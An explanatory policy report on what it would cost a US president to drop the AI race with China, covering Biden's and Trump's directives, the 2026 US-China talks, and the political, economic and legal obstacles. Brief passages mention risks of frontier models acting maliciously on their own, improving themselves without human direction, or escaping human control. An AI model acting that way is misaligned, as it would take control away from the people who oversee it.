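# What it would cost a US president to give up the policy of winning the AI race

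## What the United States has committed itself to

US race policy is the set of executive commitments whose stated aim is to keep American artificial intelligence (AI) ahead of China's. It has four main parts: a memorandum President Joe Biden sent to the security agencies in October 2024, a national plan President Donald Trump published in July 2025, rules restricting the sale of AI chips to China, and Trump's public backing for private investment in data centres, beginning with the Stargate project in January 2025. The contest is mainly over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

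Such systems also carry dangers, and in 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about them. A US president might go further and conclude that the two countries should limit frontier AI together. He would then have to break some promises that he or his predecessors had made, at a political cost. Political cost here means the approval, votes, party support, legislation or donors that a president loses by making a decision. The size of that cost would depend first on what was promised.

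### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to the security agencies, with no force beyond the executive branch. Biden issued one, known to officials as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. This *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives: the United States would lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; its security agencies would use powerful AI, with safeguards; and the government would keep working on an international framework for the technology. Success therefore meant leading on global norms as well as in the technology itself.

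Biden justified the goal of leading in AI by warning that a government that moved too slowly would lose ground to "strategic competitors", who might soon spend more on research than American developers could match without help. He therefore told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI specialists to enter the country, to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and to protect American models from espionage. The text does not name China, though few readers can have doubted that it was the chief competitor.

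Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting AI norms through the United Nations, the G7 and technical organisations. The strategy had to include guidance on engaging with competitors. He cited the regimes against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as precedents, the closest he came to the idea of restraint between rivals. But the norms concerned safe and lawful use, and he proposed no limit on how capable AI systems could become.

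Biden relied on testing to address risk. The AI Safety Institute, an office within the Commerce Department, had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. The Energy Department took on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency built up classified testing for cyber threats. If the institute found a serious danger, it could inform the developer and recommend remedies, but Biden gave it no power to stop a release.

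### Trump's plan to win the race

Trump revoked Biden's earlier executive order on AI on the day he returned to office, and within the week he ordered his own plan. (An executive order is a president's written directive to the executive branch, which a later president can revoke.) The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Three of Trump's advisers signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios for science, David Sacks for AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio for national security. They wrote that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it as it had won the space race. They reasoned that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

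The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under innovation, Trump's advisers asked agencies to find and repeal rules that slow AI development, and to consider a state's AI regulation when handing out AI-related money. Under infrastructure, they called for faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres and a larger electricity grid, which they summed up as "Build, Baby, Build!" Under diplomacy and security, they recommended exporting American AI to allies and denying advanced chips to adversaries.

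The plan refers to China throughout, while Biden's text does not mention it. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the database copy of the recommendations, devotes a whole item to countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It lists the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the bodies that set telecommunications and internet standards. According to the plan, too many of these bodies' efforts had favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommends that American diplomats argue there for rules that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. It also recommends coordinating export controls among groups of willing countries, so as not to rely solely on multilateral treaty bodies, but makes no provision for an agreement with Beijing.

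America's AI Action Plan concedes that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends a research programme on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and methods of control. It also calls for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models with their developers for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Part of the plan's reasoning is competitive. Because American models lead, their dangers give a preview of what adversaries will soon possess.

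### What survived the change of president

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose third section "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, and the guidance that agencies had issued under it. Biden's memorandum had been in force for less than twenty months. The new one commits the administration to "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, again without naming China, and orders the security agencies to adopt the newest commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes Biden's memorandum as outdated and burdensome.

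Analysts disagree about how much changed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow and former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect security agencies, above all in the principle that human commanders answer for what AI does. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, another fellow of the Council and formerly of the National Security Agency, pointed to a change of method. Biden had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests and had pressed for shared international norms, whereas Trump brought testing inside the security agencies and wrote assurance into their contracts. Privacy advocates saw a loss of protection, objecting in EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump's text mentions civil liberties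 but gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, nonetheless saw the June memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution after an early period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions.

These judgements are compatible, because most of them concern how the government uses AI. In the contest with China, both presidents wanted the lead, more computing power, more electricity and better protection against theft. Both also kept some testing of frontier models for the gravest dangers, with the developers' cooperation. Trump dropped the strategy for international norms. In its place, NSPM-11 only instructs the Secretary of State to share findings about threatening foreign AI with allies and partners. Neither Trump's plan nor his memorandum has a counterpart to Biden's policy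 of making it easier for foreign specialists to enter the country.

Neither Biden nor Trump accepted a limit on American frontier AI development. A successor who accepted one would depart from both their policies and could not present the change as a return to pre-2025 policy.

### Chips and data centres

Export controls require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad, in this case AI chips and the tools for making them. They are meant to keep adversaries from getting the computing power behind frontier AI. The White House plan justified the controls on both economic and military grounds. It recommended closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and checking the location of advanced chips to catch smuggling.

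On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House as they announced Stargate, a venture that planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Private investors were to provide the money, while Trump committed his support. By June 2026 the White House was counting such investment pledges among his achievements.

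### The talks of 2026

In 2026 the administration also began talking to China about AI, without withdrawing any of these commitments. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before their leaders met in September, as Zhang reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, focused on setting up a channel for emergencies.

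Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington for three days of talks that ended on 26 September. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments then published statements saying they would create a means of communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session in November. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a substitute for the term AI because he dislikes the suggestion that the technology is fake. In most writing on AI, superintelligence instead means a system far more capable than any human.

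The two countries committed to little in writing. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel can stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it leaves both countries free to develop whatever they like. On the day Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he did not want to open up its work to a country that was behind. Chinese officials were warmer about the talks and described them as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

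Two domestic steps followed. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported that day. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Gizmodo reported, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its report is due after 120 days, in early 2027. Both steps concern the government's relations with American companies, and neither depends on what China does.

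In November Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries would promptly warn each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, carries his remarks. They describe an American official's expectations, and sharing test methods would not amount to an agreement on what to do when a model fails a test.

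Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, but he left its scope open. According to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording would cover even the targeting software of a single drone, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation.

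The US-funded broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Without a text, nobody outside the room can tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he would describe it as Bessent did. The American rules are also being revised, since Trump had ordered the Pentagon in June to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The understanding may prove important, but so far it rests on an official's oral account of a conversation.

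It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Neither the Reuters account of his interview after the trip nor VOA's report mentions a session. The leaders may have dealt with the subject themselves, or officials may have let the date pass without a session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

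The United States kept competing with China during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. Licensed sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip remained possible. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. In his APEC speech, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to be careful" with it.

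### What would count as a change of course

Mutual restraint means that the United States and China both accept limits on developing or deploying the most capable AI, such as a shared cap on the computing power used to train a model or a joint rule that no company may release a model that fails certain tests. A reversal means that a president replaces the race policy, in whole or in part, with mutual restraint. Neither talks alone nor a US halt while China continues would count as a reversal.

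By this standard, the United States did not reverse its policy in 2026. The dialogue and the incident channel set no limits, and the accord leaves China out. The understanding on military decisions comes closest to a reversal, because it would restrict one use of AI by both countries. But it is narrow and unwritten, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between them.

A president who did want to change course could give up four different things, and he would not have to give them up together.

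- **The slogan** is the claim that the country is in a race which it must win. Dropping it would alter no rule and close no data centre. It is also what voters have heard most plainly, so a president who kept every programme and merely stopped talking about winning might still face the charge of surrender.
- **The support for faster development** consists of the removal of regulations, the rapid adoption of AI by government and the refusal to set limits on what companies may build. Mutual restraint bears on this most directly. A president could not honour a joint ceiling on frontier AI while urging American laboratories past it.
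- **The chip controls** have a less obvious relation to restraint. A president might loosen them as a concession to Beijing, but he might equally keep them as leverage, or adapt the location checks in Trump's plan to verify an agreement. He might also loosen them purely for the sake of sales. More chips for China, with no limit on either side, would weaken the race policy and bring no restraint in return.
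- **The build-out** is the construction of data centres and power supply, which companies finance and the government assists with permits and land. Data centres run existing models for customers as well as training new ones. A limit on training alone could leave much of the construction standing, though investors who had counted on ever larger models would lose part of what they paid for.

How much a president would lose by abandoning each commitment depends on how firmly it binds him. A commitment can bind him legally, politically or economically. It binds him legally when a statute, regulation or contract requires something of him until someone with the authority to change it does so. It binds him politically when he can lawfully abandon it but voters, his party or members of Congress will punish him for doing so. It binds him economically when companies, lenders and workers have staked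 so much on it that a change would cause losses large enough to affect him through the markets, employment or his donors.

A president who dropped the slogan would face only political obstacles. The chip controls are legal rules with defenders in Congress, so changing them would raise both legal and political obstacles. The main obstacle to abandoning the build-out is financial, and it grows with every data centre that companies finish. Support for faster development rests largely on presidential directives of the kind that Trump discarded in a single line in June 2026, but the companies that benefit from it are also the ones paying for the data centres.

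## Four views of what a change of course would cost

Politicians and commentators disagree about what a president would lose by agreeing with China to limit AI. Some of their arguments imply that being accused of surrender would ruin him. Others suggest that he could change course with little political damage, because presidents made most of the race policy through executive action. After the midterm elections of November 2026, strategists in both parties thought that slowing AI would win votes. Several commentators thought voters mattered less than the investors and donors with money in AI.

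Few of these people directly addressed what the president would lose. Most argued about whether slowing AI would be good for the country, but a policy can be good for the country and still end the career of the president who adopts it. Applying their arguments to the president requires a further assumption about how voters, parties or investors would react, which the politicians mostly left unstated.

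### Ruinous, because it would look like surrender

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down, Trump explained why he would not. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). If the winner takes everything, any delay that lets a rival catch up risks total defeat. In June, David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science council, put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could hand it to China (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

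Both men also assumed that China would carry on. Sacks wrote on 13 September that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement", in a post that The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces. Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November that "if we don't have it, China's going to have it", and that China had no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

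The last premise is that both American parties would treat losing the lead as a national defeat. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI "we will lose the race to China" (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). At a hearing in June, members of both parties backed keeping the lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). In a Senate debate in Iowa, the Republican Ashley Hinson said that China must not win the race, and her Democratic opponent, Josh Turek, agreed that the country should "not cede ground". *Washington's China tech race meets reality*, an opinion piece in China's state-run Global Times, cites the exchange as evidence that Congress will not soften.

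The House also has a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It was created in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, with 146 Democrats in favour, according to VOA's *Moolenaar urges next Congress to continue bipartisan China committee* (2026). Its chair, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, wants the next Congress to renew it because competition over AI is intensifying.

None of these people said what would happen to a president who accepted limits, so the prediction of ruin is an inference from their premises. Trump's own language suggests how opponents would attack a president who signed a limit. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, he described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that made only China happy, and told "Traitors" to beware.

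The strength of the argument depends partly on the size of the US lead. In late September Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, longer than Sacks's estimate in June, and according to a Hindustan Times column later that autumn, the lead was widening. If these assessments are right, the United States could slow down for some months and still be ahead. A president who claims a secure lead therefore has a harder time arguing that a pause is too risky.

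It depends even more on China. When Trump, Johnson and Sacks spoke in September, they were mainly resisting American rules, which would bind only American companies. Mutual restraint would bind Chinese companies too, so the argument applies to it only if China refuses to sign or cheats. Sacks expected a refusal, and he has some evidence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American laboratories in slowing down, and none answered by his deadline, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. But the silence of three companies is weak evidence of what President Xi Jinping would sign.

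Democrats might not object to a change of course. On 23 September seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models. They wanted ways to verify compliance, and they asked him to consider a mutual pause. In the letter, described in IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, they also questioned Trump's claim that China has no guardrails, since China reportedly requires companies to test and register some AI applications. Khanna went further and called for a binding treaty, arguing that neither country wins "if humans lose control of this technology".

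Even so, seventeen is a minority of Senate Democrats, and a senator risks little by urging a deal on a president of the other party. At the same time, their leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump to further restrict China's access to chips. A president who reached an agreement would probably divide the Democrats and draw the harshest criticism from Republicans.

After the midterms, Trump told *60 Minutes* that he did not "mind guardrails" so long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to the Reuters report *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Taken literally, that condition would allow an agreement that froze both countries where they stood, with the United States ahead. China would have more reason than the United States to object to such an agreement.

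### Leaders trapped by their own rhetoric

Presidents have told voters for years that the country must win the AI race, and this may itself make changing course politically harder. Political scientists use the term "rhetorical entrapment" for cases where a leader has justified a policy in public and cannot drop it without looking weak or dishonest, even if he no longer believes in it.

Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), asked why great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan kept expanding after expansion had begun to harm them. He found that armies, industries and other groups with a stake in some part of the expansion traded support with one another. Together they won public support for all of it by spreading strategic myths, such as the claim that a state can be secure only by expanding. Leaders who later wanted to retreat found that much of the public, and some of their own colleagues,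 had come to believe the myths, an effect Snyder called blowback.

Frank Schimmelfennig's "The Community Trap" (2001) describes how governments can be bound by commitments they don't believe in. It examines why the European Union agreed to admit the countries of central and eastern Europe when several member governments expected to lose by it. Those governments had professed a commitment to a united, democratic Europe for decades. When supporters of enlargement quoted that commitment back at them, they gave way because openly refusing would have damaged their reputation for meaning what they said.

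Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied a similar worry to AI in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018). They argued that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing yet, because it encourages developers to put speed before safety and makes cooperation between countries harder. They were concerned with the risk to the world and did not estimate what a president would lose by abandoning such talk.

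*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, a left-wing opinion article in Common Dreams, makes a case about the United States that resembles Snyder's account of interested groups and useful myths. It says executives and officials invoke China to justify an AI programme that most Americans dislike. It cites Kevin O'Leary, a businessman planning a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah despite local opposition, who told a CNN panel that anyone who wanted China to take over should "just stop building data centers". The article shows that people with a financial interest use the argument about China, but not that the argument is false or that O'Leary disbelieves it.

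Blowback requires a public that believes in the race, however, and in 2026 many voters were unmoved. Trump warned a rally in Ohio that data centres would go to China if Americans turned them away. Voters then backed restrictions in 38 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a Reuters count repeated in Global Times. They were deciding about electricity, water and land near their homes, and some might still resent a concession to Xi. But the appeal to the race did not persuade them to accept that burden, which suggests that it influences voters less than politicians assume.

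Schimmelfennig's trap can also catch a president who refuses limits. Trump's critics can remind him of his own calls for care with AI, his accord with the six companies and his openness to guardrails. A successor would have more freedom because he could say he had never promised to win the race. But a Democrat would have to explain why Biden's memorandum also put American leadership first.

### Cheap, because presidents made the policy by decree

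The first argument that a change of course would cost little is that the commitments are presidential directives. Trump discarded Biden's directives on AI, including one that called for testing and international norms, with only a signature and without asking Congress. A president should be able to drop a directive that calls for dominance in the same way.

Trump has also changed his approach to China and AI many times without losing his followers. The Hindustan Times column says he "invents China policy daily out of his hip pocket". In September he called the dangers of AI a hoax, but within eight weeks he was offering to work with Democrats on safeguards. In June his administration, which opposed binding rules for AI companies, banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity protections. Garekar notes that the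 administration had to use export-control law because no statute specifically covers AI safety. The ban shows that a president can stop a frontier model quickly even without such a statute, at least for a short time.

Nolan Higdon, a critic of the AI industry, argues in Random Lengths News that these shifts fit a pattern. He calls Trump's hostility to China "an instrument rather than a principle", which Trump sets aside whenever it threatens the AI economy. His chief example is Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. In November 2026 Nvidia asked Huang to step down after allegations that included an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. Eleven days later the board reinstated him because Trump had persuaded it to. Trump would probably not have taken that risk if he depended on his reputation as a China hawk.

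Neither writer concludes that Trump could give up the race with little harm to himself. The columnist argues against making strategy in a panic and sees little sign that China wants to manage AI jointly. Higdon expects Trump's inconsistency to hurt him when the new Congress arrives. The claim that reversal would do him little harm extends their observations, and it has two problems.

Most of these shifts favoured American technology companies, or at least cost them little. Huang's return pleased Nvidia's shareholders, as did the earlier permission to sell some chips to China. Mutual restraint would displease many of the same people. Trump can surprise his party when industry is on his side, but that does not show he could do so with industry against him. He has met resistance even with industry's support. After Huang testified to Congress, Moolenaar accused Nvidia of a disregard for national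 security that had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to Republic World's *Nvidia Showed 'Disregard' for National Security, Endangered US AI Lead*.

The other difficulty is that an easy reversal might not last. If one American president can abandon the race with a signature, the next can resume it the same way, and China knows this. Xi would have little reason to hold back Chinese laboratories in return for a promise that might lapse in January 2029. To make the promise credible, a president would probably have to put it into a treaty or a statute, as Khanna wants, and that would take votes in Congress that the original policy never required.

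### Profitable, because voters want AI slowed

On 3 November, Republicans lost the House, the Senate and statewide offices in states as conservative as Texas and Kansas. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) calls the result "an extraordinary midterm repudiation". Many Democrats concluded that concern about AI wins elections. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, told his party's leaders in a letter of 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026) that they had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election and should spend it on affordability, accountability and AI safety. He suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human direction. Barack Obama had already urged Democrats to campaign on AI, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

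Some Republicans agreed. Two days after the vote, Sean Spicer, once Trump's press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's accord with the companies into law before 2028. Miller and Morris interviewed angrier party activists for *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون* ("The United States turns on the barons of Silicon Valley"). Brendan Steinhauser, a strategist from the Tea Party movement, wanted Republicans to distance themselves from Sacks, Huang and Elon Musk. Amy Kremer, who helped to organise Trump's rally of 6 January 2021, said that Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters. Even Sacks conceded in September that fear of AI had electoral value, telling CBS News that political actors had an incentive to amplify it, though he meant this as a complaint about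 a "panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

These people do address political cost. They argue that voters distrust the AI companies and want them to slow down, and that enough voters care about this to decide elections. They conclude that voters would reward a president who slowed AI by agreement with China.

There is plenty of evidence for the distrust, but its effect on votes is less certain. The Associated Press found that only about a quarter of voters considered data centres decisive in their choice for Congress, behind corruption and the cost of living, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة التكنولوجيا بعد الانتخابات... نهاية «شهر العسل» أم إعادة تفاوض على النفوذ؟*, an Arabic analysis of the result. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account drawing on Politico, reports that AI and data centres were a decisive or central factor for 56 per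 cent. The difference in wording may explain part of the gap. Voters were also unhappy about inflation and the war with Iran, so it is unclear how much of the Republican defeat was due to AI.

A politician who switches late to the popular position can still lose. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Trump ally in a close race, had encouraged data centres and then ordered a moratorium on them, as Leubsdorf (2026) described before the election in *Trump's adamant AI stance*. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to halt new data centres. Voters may have doubted his conversion, or they may have been voting about something else.

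The weakest step in the argument is the one from slowing AI to making a deal with China. Hickenlooper did not mention China in his letter, and Spicer wanted to legislate an accord between the White House and American companies. A president could answer most complaints about data centres by protecting households from higher electricity bills and giving towns a veto over construction, without restricting frontier AI. He could also restrict American laboratories without asking anything of Beijing. That would please many of the same voters, but opponents could accuse him of letting China race ahead. The best electoral argument for an agreement binding both countries is that it might protect him from that accusation, rather than that diplomacy is popular.

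Leubsdorf quotes the conservative columnist Peggy Noonan, who warned that Trump had invited a "legacy-killing disaster" by betting that nothing would go wrong with AI while he was president. Any estimate of what a president would lose by reversing the policy has to be weighed against the possible losses from keeping it. If a serious accident happened, a president who had dismissed the danger as a hoax would be blamed, while one who had sought limits could point to the attempt. Before an accident, a president who seeks limits can point only to harm that has not happened, which is usually a hard way to win votes.

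Trump is in his second term and cannot run again, so the votes at stake belong to his party and to whoever follows him. He might care less than other politicians about both losing and winning them.

### Expensive, because the economy depends on the build-out

People who think the main cost would be economic believe slogans matter little. Higdon describes a "speculative AI economy that sustains his presidency", and cites estimates that AI accounts for about half of the growth in 2026 of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. On this view, a president can say what he likes about China as long as companies keep building data centres and share prices keep rising. If he agreed to a limit that made investors doubt the future of AI, growth would slow, households would lose savings, and his party would lose its donors.

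Trump has made part of this argument. Garekar quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He was questioning their judgement, but the remark implies that he thinks strict limits would destroy the companies that much of the market's growth depends on.

Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 40 per cent when Huang stepped down, wiping out more than $1 trillion, and jumped by 31 per cent in the day after his return, by Higdon's account. Between its peak in October and that return, the S&P 500 lost $5.5 trillion. These figures show how much wealth depends on confidence in one company, but not what an agreement with China would do. Investors were reacting to a scandal and a change of management, and the S&P 500's fall also spanned an election that brought the industry's critics to power. A limit that a government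 announced in advance and applied to Chinese competitors as well might frighten investors less, or it might frighten them more if they took it as a permanent ceiling on what AI could earn.

Campaign money looks like a weaker constraint after the midterms. Miller and Morris report that Republican committees and allied groups received more than $600 million from technology donors, but the party lost both chambers. Musk spent over $200 million on the Republican candidates for governor and senator in Texas, and both lost. Groups in favour of regulating AI outspent groups that backed the industry in the midterms, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to ynet. Those figures cover organisations that campaign on AI and leave out most of what technology executives gave to the parties.

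The industry can also shift its donations to the other party. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, predicted that the technology companies would go back to supporting the left, and several had hired lobbyists with Democratic connections before the vote. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might therefore have the industry's donors and want to keep them.

Gao Zihao, a Chinese commentator, expects the dependence on capital to outlast the change in Congress. *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises his prediction that Democrats will make companies pay more of the cost of electricity and infrastructure and accept some accountability, but that investors will still decide what gets built. He expects policy towards China to return to the systematic containment of the Biden years, with a limited dialogue on security. If Gao is right, a president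 could regulate the industry at home and still find no support for restraint abroad.

### Where the views part

A lot depends on how much of the race policy a president can legally undo on his own. Congress can also move against him, for instance by writing the chip controls into law so that he has nothing to offer Beijing. Some of the Democrats who take over in January 2027 support a pact with China, some support tighter controls, and some support both.

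Politicians tend to treat two questions about voters as one. The first is whether voters punish a president for breaking his word, whatever his reason. The second is whether they want the result he is trying to get by breaking it. A president might lose support for his inconsistency but gain more for the result, or lose more than he gains. His party's activists and members of Congress may judge him differently from the wider public, and they can hurt him sooner.

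The economic cost of reversal depends on how much growth relies on investment in AI, and on how much of that investment a limit on the most capable models would stop. If investors could absorb the limit, the strongest practical objection to reversal would be gone, but a crash would far outweigh any gain in popularity.

Finally, earlier presidents have promised to prevail over a rival and then come to terms with it. The seventeen senators cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as proof that enemies can verify each other's restraint. The presidents who signed those agreements had to defend them at home against opponents who accused them of giving away an American advantage.

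## What a president can undo alone, and what he cannot

A president could withdraw most of the race policy without asking Congress, and some of it within hours. But this would not slow the AI laboratories, because companies develop frontier models for the profit they expect and would continue without his encouragement. To slow them, he would have to impose limits, and Congress has given him only scattered powers to do that.

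The parts of the race policy differ in who can end them and who could object in court.

| Instrument | Who can end it | How fast | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | The president | At once | In practice, nobody |
| Executive orders and national security memoranda | The president | At once | Almost nobody, unless he breaks the Constitution |
| Ordinary agency rules | The agency | Often a year or more | Companies, states or people whom the change harms |
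| Export-control rules | The Commerce Department | Days | Very few, on narrow grounds |
| Permits | The agency that issued them | Months, on grounds set by statute | The permit holder |
| Leases and loans | The agency that signed them | At once, but it may owe damages | The company |
| Equity stakes | The agency that holds them | As fast as it finds buyers | Rarely anyone |

### Orders and memoranda

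America's AI Action Plan has the least legal force. It contains more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. A president could withdraw it with a press release. A company or a state would have nothing to challenge in court until an agency acted on one of the recommendations.

Trump had called for the plan in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which he signed three days after taking office. A later president can revoke that order by signing another, with no notice period and no vote. National security memoranda work the same way. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ends with a standard clause saying that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a supplier that had built its business on the memorandum could not sue to keep it in force. Trump also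 ordered a classified annex to that memorandum, so a successor would have to replace some instructions that the public cannot see.

The main statute for challenging federal decisions is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. It requires agencies to publish most rules in draft and consider comments, and it lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover the president. Massachusetts had sued after it lost a House seat following the 1990 census because of how the government counted federal employees stationed abroad, but the president took the last step in allotting seats. The Court ruled that he is not an "agency" and that, out of respect for the separation of powers, it would not apply the act to him unless Congress had expressly said so.

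Courts can still stop a president who violates the Constitution, or officials who carry out an order without legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ended President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because no law had authorised it. Being blocked in court is a serious risk for a president who wants to give private companies orders, but hardly a risk for one who only wants to withdraw a directive, because that takes away nothing the law had guaranteed to anyone.

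### How Trump revoked Biden's AI order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main directive on safe AI, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. According to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, the revocation is item (ggg) in Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's directives at once. Trump did not have to justify each revocation separately.

Undoing what agencies had done under Biden's order took longer than revoking it. They had spent more than a year writing guidance, setting up offices and collecting information. In Executive Order 14179, Trump told his advisers to look for actions that conflicted with his new policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed. The White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on agencies' own use of AI in April 2025, but the AI Safety Institute continued under its new name.

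Biden had also required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make them report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and Trump's appointees never completed it. If Commerce had finished the rule before Biden left, it would have needed a second rule to repeal it. A president who wants his AI policy to outlast him therefore has reason to turn directives into regulations early in his term.

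Trump was slower to revoke another of Biden's orders, on building AI data centres, which Biden signed six days before leaving office. Trump left it in force for six months. On the day he published the Action Plan, he replaced it with his own order to speed up permits. He had less reason to hurry because he also wanted the data centres.

### Which orders presidents revoke

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders alone. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) uses survival analysis, a statistical method for finding what affects how long something lasts, to study orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. Presidents were more likely to revoke orders from predecessors whose politics were very different from their own. Orders lasted longer if they rested on a statute, dealt with foreign policy, or were issued by a president whose opponents controlled Congress. Thrower argues that these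 orders last longer because they tend to be less controversial.

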